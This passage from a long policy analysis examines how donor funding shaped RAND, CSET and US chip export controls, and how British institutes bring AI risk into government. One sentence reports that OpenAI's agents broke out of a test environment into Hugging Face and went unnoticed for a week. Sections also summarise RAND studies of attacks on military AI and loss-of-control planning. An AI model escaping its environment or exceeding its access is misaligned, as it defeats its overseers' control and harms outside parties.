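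Still, this is good evidence against the cruder charge that donors controlled RAND's findings. Open Philanthropy was funding RAND to work on both AI and biosecurity, and RAND published a result that weakened one of the main arguments for treating the two together as an emergency. Donors who controlled the findings would have wanted to stop a study like this, though one study can't rule out pressure elsewhere.

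### Did officials hear from anyone else?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was among the sharpest critics in Politico's October article, calling the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He had testified at a Senate hearing that March alongside Matheny and Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-25*, 2023). Deborah Raji, another critic, attended one of the Senate's closed forums on AI in September.

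Alstott's hearing was less varied. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists him with witnesses including Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies and Dewey Murdick of CSET, which got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. Senators may not have known that two of the organizations they heard from, RAND and CSET, had the same donor.

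The order itself is the strongest evidence that other advice also influenced it. Only one of its eight principles was mainly about safety and security. Others covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, which critics had feared the government would neglect. Under the civil rights principle, the administration promised to build on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Venkatasubramanian had helped to write.

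Venkatasubramanian also worried that Congress pays so little attention to technology that, as he told Politico, "we get one shot". If so, a well-funded group can crowd out its rivals without excluding them. Hiday replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. Analysts can hire more colleagues to do this, but a senator with one adviser on AI would find it harder to consider both.

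In 2023 the three senators leading AI legislation with Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program had no policy goals and didn't select fellows for their views on long-term risk. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document was more ambiguous. It said the program would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

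Zwetsloot also said that the government should have its own experts so that it would no longer need fellowships like his. Until it does, donors' interests will partly determine which experts are available to officials. This is a problem, but it would be odd to blame RAND alone for it.

### Who stood to gain?

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and still held the shares when RAND worked on the order. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Matheny, by contrast, would not have made money from Anthropic's success, though he could still have felt loyal to the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company, and Hiday called Matheny "a financially disinterested trustee".

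The charge of private gain also depends on whether the order helped Anthropic. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies because only some companies could cope with it. But Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that rules for frontier models put costs on companies with vast resources, not on smaller ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

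Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on the threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year, but 10% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Requiring every developer to have a license would therefore protect the leaders, as Raji feared. But the order's main reporting rule started at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Alstott described as several times more than anyone had yet used to train an AI system, so small companies would be exempt until they grew large.

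The order did not include licensing, although Alstott had spent months promoting the idea. It also directed agencies to address the risk of dominant firms using chips, computing power and data to hold back competitors. That made it a poor way to enrich an investor in Anthropic. RAND's advice may have been mistaken, but private profit is not a convincing explanation for it.

### The accusations of 2026

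Moskovitz's stake became much more valuable, and the accusations returned. In April the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Matheny, while working in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan then helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. He replied that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

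This accusation is against CSET, Buchanan and Matheny. RAND is involved only as Matheny's current employer, because the events happened between March 2021 and June 2022, before Open Philanthropy's first gift in the table. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to CSET didn't mean its donors were dictating anyone's opinions.

In September, the writer Kevin Bass made a wider accusation, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He argued that frightening news coverage and favorable safety reviews both raise the value of the shares. Protos had not checked the claims, and its summary doesn't mention RAND. Days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier,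 2026) made a similar complaint about organizations that warn of harm from AI.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025. Forbes later valued the stake at $500 million and estimated that it was at most 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026, 0.8 percent would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says the shares did not literally go to his organization.

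Moving the shares largely answers the complaint that Moskovitz would profit personally. Some conflict remains, because a foundation whose shares rise in value has more money to give away and more influence over the field. Its staff could want to reduce the risks from AI and still find it awkward to fund work that damaged Anthropic.

RAND has taken money from the same donors, so this weaker form of the complaint does apply to it. But Bass's argument depends on METR evaluating Anthropic's models, and most of RAND's AI work is policy research that doesn't certify any company's models. RAND's *Canary* is the exception, because it describes evaluations of frontier models before their release. If officials or customers start to treat those evaluations as a reason to trust a particular Anthropic model, RAND will have to answer the same questions as METR about who paid for them.

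## Did funding Georgetown's CSET strengthen the story of a US-China AI race?

Open Philanthropy gave about three times as much to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as it gave to RAND for technology policy. Critics say the CSET money helped convince Washington that the United States and China are racing to build powerful AI, and that whoever loses may never catch up. People who believe this have a reason to hurry, which is nearly the opposite of what a funder worried about AI accidents would want.

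CSET did a lot to show officials how to act on the rivalry with China, above all by restricting advanced chips. There is much less evidence that it convinced them that they were in a race, and its main funder had warned from the start against thinking that way.

### What the funder hoped for

CSET opened in January 2019 under Matheny with a founding grant of $55 million. Georgetown called it the country's largest center on AI and policy. Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The funder had checked Matheny's reputation with defense and intelligence leaders and thought him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology.

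Much of the reasoning came from *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig argued that security officials care too much about being ahead in technology, which doesn't prevent accidents or the harm that can arise when several countries' new weapons and plans interact, as in 1914. Open Philanthropy feared AI arms races and first strikes by countries afraid of losing their weapons, and wrote that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse. It wanted officials to have cautious, well-informed advisers before they had to make the big decisions about AI.

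CSET planned to study technology in the countries that American officials cared about, brief those officials on practical options, and prepare its own staff for government jobs. The founding team suited this plan. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source unit. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing.

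China was therefore part of the design. Officials who asked a new think tank about AI in 2019 were likely to ask what China was doing, and good answers would lead them to ask more. The funder listed several risks, including that CSET might attract regulation too early, but not that it might add to the preoccupation with superiority that Danzig had described.

### How much CSET received

| Award date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
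|---|---|---:|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Founding grant, over five years |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2 million | CyberAI program, over two years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.92 million | General support, over three years |

The Washington Examiner reported that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, about 5 percent less than the $101.92 million in the funder's grant database. The lower figure may come from a CSET announcement of a $42 million increase in its main grant, since $55 million plus $42 million is $97 million. But the two 2021 grants total nearly $47 million, including the $38.92 million listed in Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

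The dates matter more than the $5 million difference. Open Philanthropy awarded the money by 2021, but CSET expected it to last until 2025, which works out to about $17 million a year. A reader of the Examiner might infer $32 million a year.

CSET depended on one donor far more than RAND did. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Jason Matheny as director, said the funding let researchers choose important topics without having to produce quick results for a client. But they still needed Open Philanthropy's goodwill. The funder had written in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny went to the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy made its second-largest grant to CSET.

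### From research on chips to export controls

CSET's best-known contribution to policy toward China began with Khan and Flynn's (2020) *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. It pointed out that China was investing tens of billions of dollars in chip factories but could not run advanced ones without specialized equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those three countries refused to sell it, China would have to keep buying its best chips from abroad. The democracies could then block sales to particular Chinese buyers or for particular uses, such as weapons and surveillance.

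A later CSET brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, added the safety argument that by controlling production, the United States and its allies could ensure that technologies that rely on advanced chips were "developed and deployed safely and ethically". This assumes that those countries would themselves be careful, which Danzig had doubted.

Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's CyberAI project, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that officials should worry less about who has the most data and more about computing power. Researchers had just published evidence that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. If this pattern held, a country without advanced chips would struggle to build the best AI.

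In 2021 several of these people joined the Biden administration. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan names the small group that pressed for chip controls there: Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. At least three of the five had CSET connections. Khan had written its chip papers, and Chhabra was lead author of a September 2020 CSET paper on intelligence. By September 30, 2022, when he spoke at Brookings' *Global China* event, Chhabra was senior director for technology at the National Security Council.

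A week later, on October 7, the administration announced the controls. They stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is another Washington think tank.)

The policy only partly matched Khan and Flynn's paper. They had proposed restricting chips for particular users and uses, but the administration went further and cut off all of China from the most advanced chips. It did less than they proposed on chipmaking equipment, which was the main part of their plan. The United States could have imposed a near-blanket ban through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, but it negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead. Jordan Schneider, the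 host of ChinaTalk, said that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began.

Khan says in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* that few people cared about chip policy when he was at CSET, so researchers had time to put ideas "on the shelf for when the policy window opened". At the National Security Council, he says, emergencies filled the day, and officials who arrived without a worked-out plan had little chance of making one. He could ask FFRDCs for ideas, but he found that officials still needed expertise of their own. CSET probably had more influence through the people it trained than through its written work.

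### Buchanan's appointment

Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, appear to have paid for Buchanan's work in the White House after Matheny brought him there. Documents that the Examiner published in April 2026 show that Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, because he came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and that the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

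Other assignments under the act have raised a more direct conflict. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, asked the White House science office about staff whose salaries came from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit with ties to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Agencies need such arrangements because the government is short of scientific and technical experts, as the law professors Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024) describe.

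A conflict of interest doesn't have to involve salary, though. Buchanan was on leave from a university whose AI policy center relied on one funder, and that funder's main donor had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic could gain if its Chinese competitors lacked chips, and in 2025 it urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. In 2024 Cruz complained that borrowed AI staff might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders".

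The best answer to this is that Khan, Flynn and Buchanan had reached their view of chips before Moskovitz had any Anthropic shares to protect. Khan and Flynn published their paper in April 2020 and Buchanan published his article that summer, while Anthropic first raised money in early 2021.

Buchanan replied that he had worked his whole career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He told the Examiner that Congress passed the act "to bring technical academics into government", and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. That addresses the legal question, but not the concentration of people from one donor's think tank in the small group working on one policy. This concentration would be a weakness even if all of them were honest and right. Buchanan calls his view of the controls "maximalist" and is glad that Jake Sullivan, the national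 security adviser, had to weigh other concerns.

The Examiner also reported that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". This seems to refer to a January 2025 framework that capped exports to most of the world, not to the 2022 controls on China. The 2022 controls had come under pressure too. By August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was bargaining directly with Trump over which chips he could sell in China. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official said that "export controls aren't in vogue".

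### The race before CSET

CSET cannot have started the story of a US-China AI race, because the story is older than the center. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Defense companies argued for a larger military role for AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. All of them had something to gain from the story and could tell it without CSET's help.

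Chip controls had other supporters. The first Trump administration restricted exports to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from semiconductors (Bown 2021, *The Missing Chips*). *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), which the Center for a New American Security published in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, called for a fresh approach to high-end technology exports. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation wanted the United States to agree on chip controls with its allies instead of imposing them alone (ITIF 2020). Some kind of chip policy toward China would probably have emerged without CSET, though perhaps later and with less attention to AI.

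Defenders of CSET can also point to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt chaired. In 2021 it warned that China's plans "should concern all Americans" and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. But the commission's influence was not fully separate from CSET's, since Matheny was a commissioner while he ran CSET and the commission cited CSET's research.

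### What CSET published

By the time of its funding increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. It gave that total without a breakdown by theme. Seven items from CSET's news listings, mostly from 2022, give some idea of what outsiders asked it about. At least five concern chips or export controls, one covers how to measure progress in American AI research, and none is clearly about AI safety. The sample is very small and comes mostly from the year of the chip controls, so it is better evidence of what Congress and journalists wanted than of what CSET studied.

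Some of CSET's research did make China look formidable. In *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), Zwetsloot and colleagues projected that Chinese universities would soon award nearly twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as American ones.

Other work pointed the opposite way. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars a year on AI research, far less than some Americans had claimed. In the same month, Imbrie and Kania (2019) suggested ways to work with China and Russia on safety in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) warned about failures that no enemy had caused. Toner, Xiao and Ding later argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Chinese language models lagged well behind, so the United States could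 regulate its companies without losing its lead.

Corrections like these don't always calm people down. CSET also found that the Chinese military depended on American technology for its AI chips. That finding could reassure a reader worried about losing a race, but an official who wanted to hold China back would see the dependence as leverage, and the administration used it that way.

### Informing officials, persuading them, and wanting a race

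People who blame CSET for the race story often combine three claims that need different evidence.

The evidence best supports the view that CSET gave useful facts to officials who already saw China as a rival. The White House, the commission on AI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee all cited its research. This fits well with Khan's account of ideas waiting on a shelf, since someone in government has to want an idea before using it.

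It is harder to say whether CSET persuaded anyone who doubted the race. Buchanan recalls arriving in 2021 with beliefs about AI and computing power that he "couldn't prove to anyone". Sullivan and other senior staff listened, even though COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of their attention. Buchanan is describing his own success, but this is decent evidence that former CSET staff convinced their superiors that chips mattered for AI, though not that they convinced anyone to see China as a competitor. Better evidence of that would be an official who had rejected the idea of a race and changed his mind after a CSET briefing, and none of these accounts names one.

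Officials also disagree with their critics about what the controls were for. Transformer traces them partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Buchanan says the administration justified them on the grounds that China could use the chips for nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that the policy made sense without any assumption about AGI. He also says that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 helped convince him and others that computing power was decisive. The administration's public reasons could have been sincere without being its only reasons.

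The claim that Open Philanthropy wanted a race has the least support. It argued at length against the pursuit of superiority on its grant page in 2019, before anyone had accused it of wanting a race. But it gave CSET another $47 million in 2021, after the chip papers were published, and CSET described its new grant agreement as a vote of confidence in its work and "policy outcomes". Open Philanthropy evidently knew what kind of research it was funding and was content with it. It may have hoped that chip controls would keep dangerous AI in more careful hands. However, the last grant came fourteen months before the controls, so it could not have been a reward for them, and a funder can approve of restricting China without wanting the United States to go faster.

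### The dispute among safety advocates

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people the same donors support. One critical article appeared in Transformer, and it discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. The article draws on research its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and others. They argue that the race story distorts debate about AI in both countries and undermines cooperation when it is most needed, and they name CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. RAND's influence is easier to trace in the case of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and deny their rivals the chips to keep up.

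Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A safety researcher with an unfamiliar worry would be tempted to do that. Sacks said at a conference in April 2026 that talk of rivalry serves particular interests (Kuo 2026, *The China Debate We're Not Having*). Jeff Ding, who had written with Toner, called the competition a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI, meaning that countries benefit from AI by spreading it through their economies over many years.

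Other safety advocates think chip controls make a slowdown easier. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice in fields such as AI safety, says in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. On this view, China keeps up partly with American help, so the United States could slow down without being overtaken if it stopped helping.

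With a lead of six months, American developers could spend up to six months on safety work before a rival that kept going caught up. If export controls stretched the lead to a year, they would have twice as long, but the controls don't require them to use that time for safety. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, took a similar estimate of the lead as proof that "every month counts". Controls could also make a negotiated slowdown harder, because a Chinese government that believes the United States wants to hold it back has less reason to trust an American offer to stop together.

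By 2026 critics were accusing the same donors of the opposite. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student newspaper the Stanford Review, describes a network partly funded by Coefficient Giving that exploited the Hugging Face break-in to win support for slowing AI down. Both accusations could be partly true, since a person can consistently want to restrict China's access to chips and slow American laboratories. But officials can accept the restrictions and refuse the slowdown, and Bessent has already rejected a pause.

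## How do British security institutes carry AI risk into government?

Britain has no direct equivalent of the FFRDC. The Ministry of Defence's laboratory, Dstl, is part of the ministry itself. An outside institute has to win commissions one at a time, or find a donor to fund its work and then an official willing to read it.

The British government also does a lot of AI safety research itself. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and briefs ministers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to, said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's first report on AI trends was "not intended to make policy recommendations". Ministers can therefore hear about loss of control from their own staff, and outside institutes are more useful for suggesting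 what to do about it.

### Four institutes and who pays for them

| Institute | Legal form | Main sources of money | Usual ways into government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) | Charity, founded in 1831 | Governments, companies, foundations and members | Events, commentary, fellows with government experience |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Nonprofit company | Donors | Policy proposals, placing experts in departments |
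| RAND Europe | European arm of the nonprofit RAND | Research contracts | Departmental commissions, crisis games |
| Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) | Part of the Alan Turing Institute, a charity | Largely government, through the Turing Institute | Briefings for officials |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the closest of the four to AI safety. Its legal name is Alpenglow Group Limited, and its CharityJob recruitment page lists only six to ten staff, though such listings are often out of date. It had received more than $2.8 million by June 2022. According to Longterm Wiki, Founders Pledge, which also supports RAND's AI work, considers it a promising place to donate.

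Both of its founders had worked in government. Angus Mercer ran external affairs and wrote speeches at the Department for International Development, according to *Angus Mercer*, a profile from CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk. Sophie Dannreuther had worked across seven departments, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*.

RAND Europe has teams in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands, its analyst Jouan told Parliament in written evidence. Its part-time associates include a former submarine captain who spent six months in the Cabinet Office and an auditor with 30 years in and around the civil service. Similarly, one of RUSI's associate fellows used to lead the Ministry of Defence's study of long-term trends in robotics and AI, according to RUSI's *Al Brown*.

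CETaS is closest to the state. Its host, the Turing Institute, is government-backed and in October 2025 was moving further toward defense and national security. The Turing Institute asked a former commander of the RAF's Air & Space Warfare Centre to advise on the change (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand*, 2025). The institutes also work together, as when CETaS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote a briefing on AI risk for British policymakers (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) three months before the government hosted the first AI safety summit.

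### What takes the place of an FFRDC

The nearest substitute is a commission from a department. In March 2024 the Ministry of Defence's AI unit and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) jointly commissioned a short study of military AI from RAND Europe. The government published it on its website as an independent report by RAND. The FCDO has since paid for more work, and RAND's *Implications of emerging technologies on strategic stability* describes a series of linked studies over several years under the FCDO's Strategic Stability Programme. These commissions give RAND Europe some of an FFRDC's continuity, but not its formal guarantees of access.

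Departments also borrow outside experts. In January 2026 DSIT announced a scheme to bring British AI experts into Whitehall, which Lord Hunt mentioned in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience helps to place experts in government, according to Longterm Wiki. Jade Leung co-wrote the centre's report *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021) and later became AISI's chief technology officer.

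Other outsiders advise part-time. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Members* (2024) lists academics and an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, with a senior civil servant as chair. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that the advisory board of the government taskforce that became AISI included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. A safety researcher on that board could raise a concern directly with the head of an intelligence agency.

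Select committees, which examine government policy, take evidence from institutes much as congressional committees do. James Black of RAND Europe gave evidence to one alongside witnesses from Palantir and King's College London, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The government normally has to reply to a committee's report, but it doesn't have to agree with it.

Getting a risk into the government's emergency planning can have more lasting effects. Hilton explains in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the Cabinet Office assesses dangers to the country in the National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and assign a department to lead preparations for it. Officials in that department then have a reason to ask for staff and money.

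The 2023 register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem, rather than as a sudden emergency with its own scenario. This suits the gradual spread of misinformation better than the sudden escape of a model. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to a Lords inquiry, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a more specific response, a risk unit in the Ministry of Defence that would run frequent scenario exercises and keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

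### Incident reporting and emergency powers

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed that the government collect reports of AI failures, as aviation and medical regulators do for accidents. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, pointed out that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had no central, up-to-date picture of them. Existing regulators would catch some incidents but would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier AI.

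He recommended three steps:

- report failures in the government's own use of AI, perhaps by extending its existing transparency standard for algorithms
- ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are
- build a team in DSIT to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database

This presents the safety concern as a matter of accident investigation and doesn't depend on a foreign enemy. The list of possible incidents includes misaligned agents alongside wrongful benefit decisions and dangerous advice from AI companions. An official who doubts that AI will ever escape control could still support the scheme because of the benefit decisions. But the same official could build a good system for benefit decisions and never address the agents.

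The idea has since reached the prime minister, though it isn't known how. On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee that he wanted international agreement on four guardrails for AI. One of them, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Downing Street didn't credit any of the four institutes.

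The idea of incident reporting could have come from many sources. Shaffer Shane himself cited support from experts, the EU and the American and Chinese governments. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) had called for a legally mandatory scheme aimed at national security threats. Then in July 2026, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that they had left the test environment. That incident made the need for prompt reporting clear without a think tank's advice.

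Burnham's version also differs in that he asked developers to report, whereas Shaffer Shane wanted departments to start with themselves. Downing Street announced no incident database. The government does plan a legal duty to report serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours. That might cover a rogue agent's attack on a power company, but it wouldn't cover an algorithm that wrongly stopped people's benefits, because that isn't an attack.

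The center's work on emergencies has a similarly mixed record. It warned in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, the lawyer Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Two months earlier, RAND had published a study by Somani and colleagues of emergency planning for loss of control. Burnham has since created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and protecting public services. But his announcement included no power to make a company shut down a dangerous model, the kind of gap the center had warned about.

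### RAND Europe's study of attacks on military AI

RAND Europe's idea began with the 2024 commission, in which British officials asked how military AI might affect relations between states. According to RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, they asked because most research had covered the battlefield or "non-military topics (e.g. AI safety)". RAND Europe also thought that debate about autonomous weapons and AGI was crowding out other subjects. At this stage it was steering British officials away from the subject that RAND's donor-funded centers in America were promoting.

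RAND published the follow-up, which the FCDO commissioned, on September 29, 2026. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines what would happen to strategic stability if someone attacked the AI systems that armed forces and critical infrastructure rely on, for instance by feeding them misleading data or disabling them. A companion study published the same day, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

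The team worked through five scenarios. Its conclusions, in RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, were that:

- AI systems that look vulnerable make British defense less credible to enemies and allies
- attacks on AI may favor the attacker over the defender
- officials may not be able to tell an ordinary malfunction from an attack, or know who was responsible
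- terrorists and other groups may be able to carry out such attacks, which makes it even harder to know whom to blame
- some communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on one could accidentally disrupt the other

Telling a malfunction from an attack is probably the most original of these problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship-tracking system malfunctions on 2 percent of days, and that an enemy attacks it on one day in 1,000 and always succeeds. When the system fails, there is about a 5 percent chance that it was attacked. In a crisis, officials might put the daily chance of an attack at 2 percent, and they would then judge the same failure about as likely to be an attack as a malfunction.

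Better engineering only partly solves this. If the system fails by itself on only one day in 1,000, even a peacetime failure is as likely to be an attack as an accident, unless the engineers have also made the system harder to attack. This is a good reason for the report's less technical recommendations. RAND wants governments to agree on red lines and communication channels with adversaries, share information with allies, and review serious incidents. It also recommends training experts outside the technical teams, raising the subject in international talks, and building sturdier systems with fallback options.

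The scenarios illustrate what an attack could lead to, but not how likely it is to work. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), also from RAND, found that many attacks meant to hide objects from American military AI were impractical because they required too much knowledge of the target. AI and the attacks on it have both changed a lot since then. The Atlantic Council's more recent *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI's weaknesses aren't fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that its speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation. That finding supports RAND Europe's worry about misreading a failure more than its worry about the attacks themselves.

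The FCDO asked for this study, so officials there have presumably read it, but a decision that changed as a result is much harder to find. Britain was already relying more on military AI when the report came out. Burnham had agreed in August to train British systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and a week before publication he announced an AI partnership with the United States, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). The report would be most useful to the officials who now have to write the details of those agreements.

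Like MITRE's ATLAS, the study is mainly about people attacking AI. It overlaps with AI safety research in examining systems that fail in ways their users don't understand, but the FCDO didn't ask about misaligned systems that pursue their own goals.

### Des Browne's call for a ban

In June 2026 RUSI published *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* on its website. In it Des Browne, a former defense secretary, argued that Britain should ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

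Browne compared AI with nuclear weapons, on which he had spent much of his career. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that this was extremely unlikely. He argued that leading AI scientists, by contrast, now say nobody knows how to control superintelligence. A nuclear weapon also can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. In his view, AISI can't protect the country because it only does research and tests models that companies choose to submit.

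AISI is more cautious. In a letter Burnham quoted in November, it said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It also described itself as highly uncertain. This supports Browne's alarm more than it supports his claim that no method now in sight can achieve control.

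A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but few other frontier developers, so most of the effect would have to come from the coalition. Browne thought this possible because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That reasoning holds for governments that already agree with him about control, but a government that expects its own laboratories to solve the problem, or that mainly fears a rival's laboratories, may still want to go ahead.

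The call to ban superintelligence in Browne's article for RUSI is his own, not the institute's. RUSI labeled the piece a guest commentary, left the copyright with him and added that his views "do not represent those of RUSI". It invites outsiders to pitch such articles. RUSI also hosted a speech by Liz Kendall, who said as technology secretary that failing to invest in British AI would be a "betrayal of British talent and British interests". That didn't make her view RUSI's position either. A call for a ban could be attributed to RUSI if it appeared as a recommendation in a report in the institute's own name.

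Readers can easily miss the distinction. The government news site Wired-Gov redistributed Browne's article under RUSI's name, with a link to "the full press release". Only the institute's name was prominent there, so a busy official could have mistaken the argument for RUSI policy.

Browne also advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. RUSI's biography page, *Lord Des Browne*, lists this role, but the article doesn't. He did tell readers he had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, so he wasn't hiding his opinion. Still, RUSI should have put the advisory role beside his name, because readers may give more weight to a former defense secretary than to an adviser to a campaign.

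ControlAI is active throughout Parliament. It drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, though such bills rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened the Lords debate in January. Later in June, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), by its chief executive, Miotti, made much the same argument as Browne about states' interests. This does not show that ControlAI wrote Browne's article. Browne had a long record on disarmament and had sat on a Lords committee on AI in weapons (House of Lords, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023).

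Ahmed reports that by July more than 125 British lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign for the government to formally recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. The government had not adopted this position. In November Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI, which is compatible with a ban but doesn't require one.

### How Britain differs from the United States

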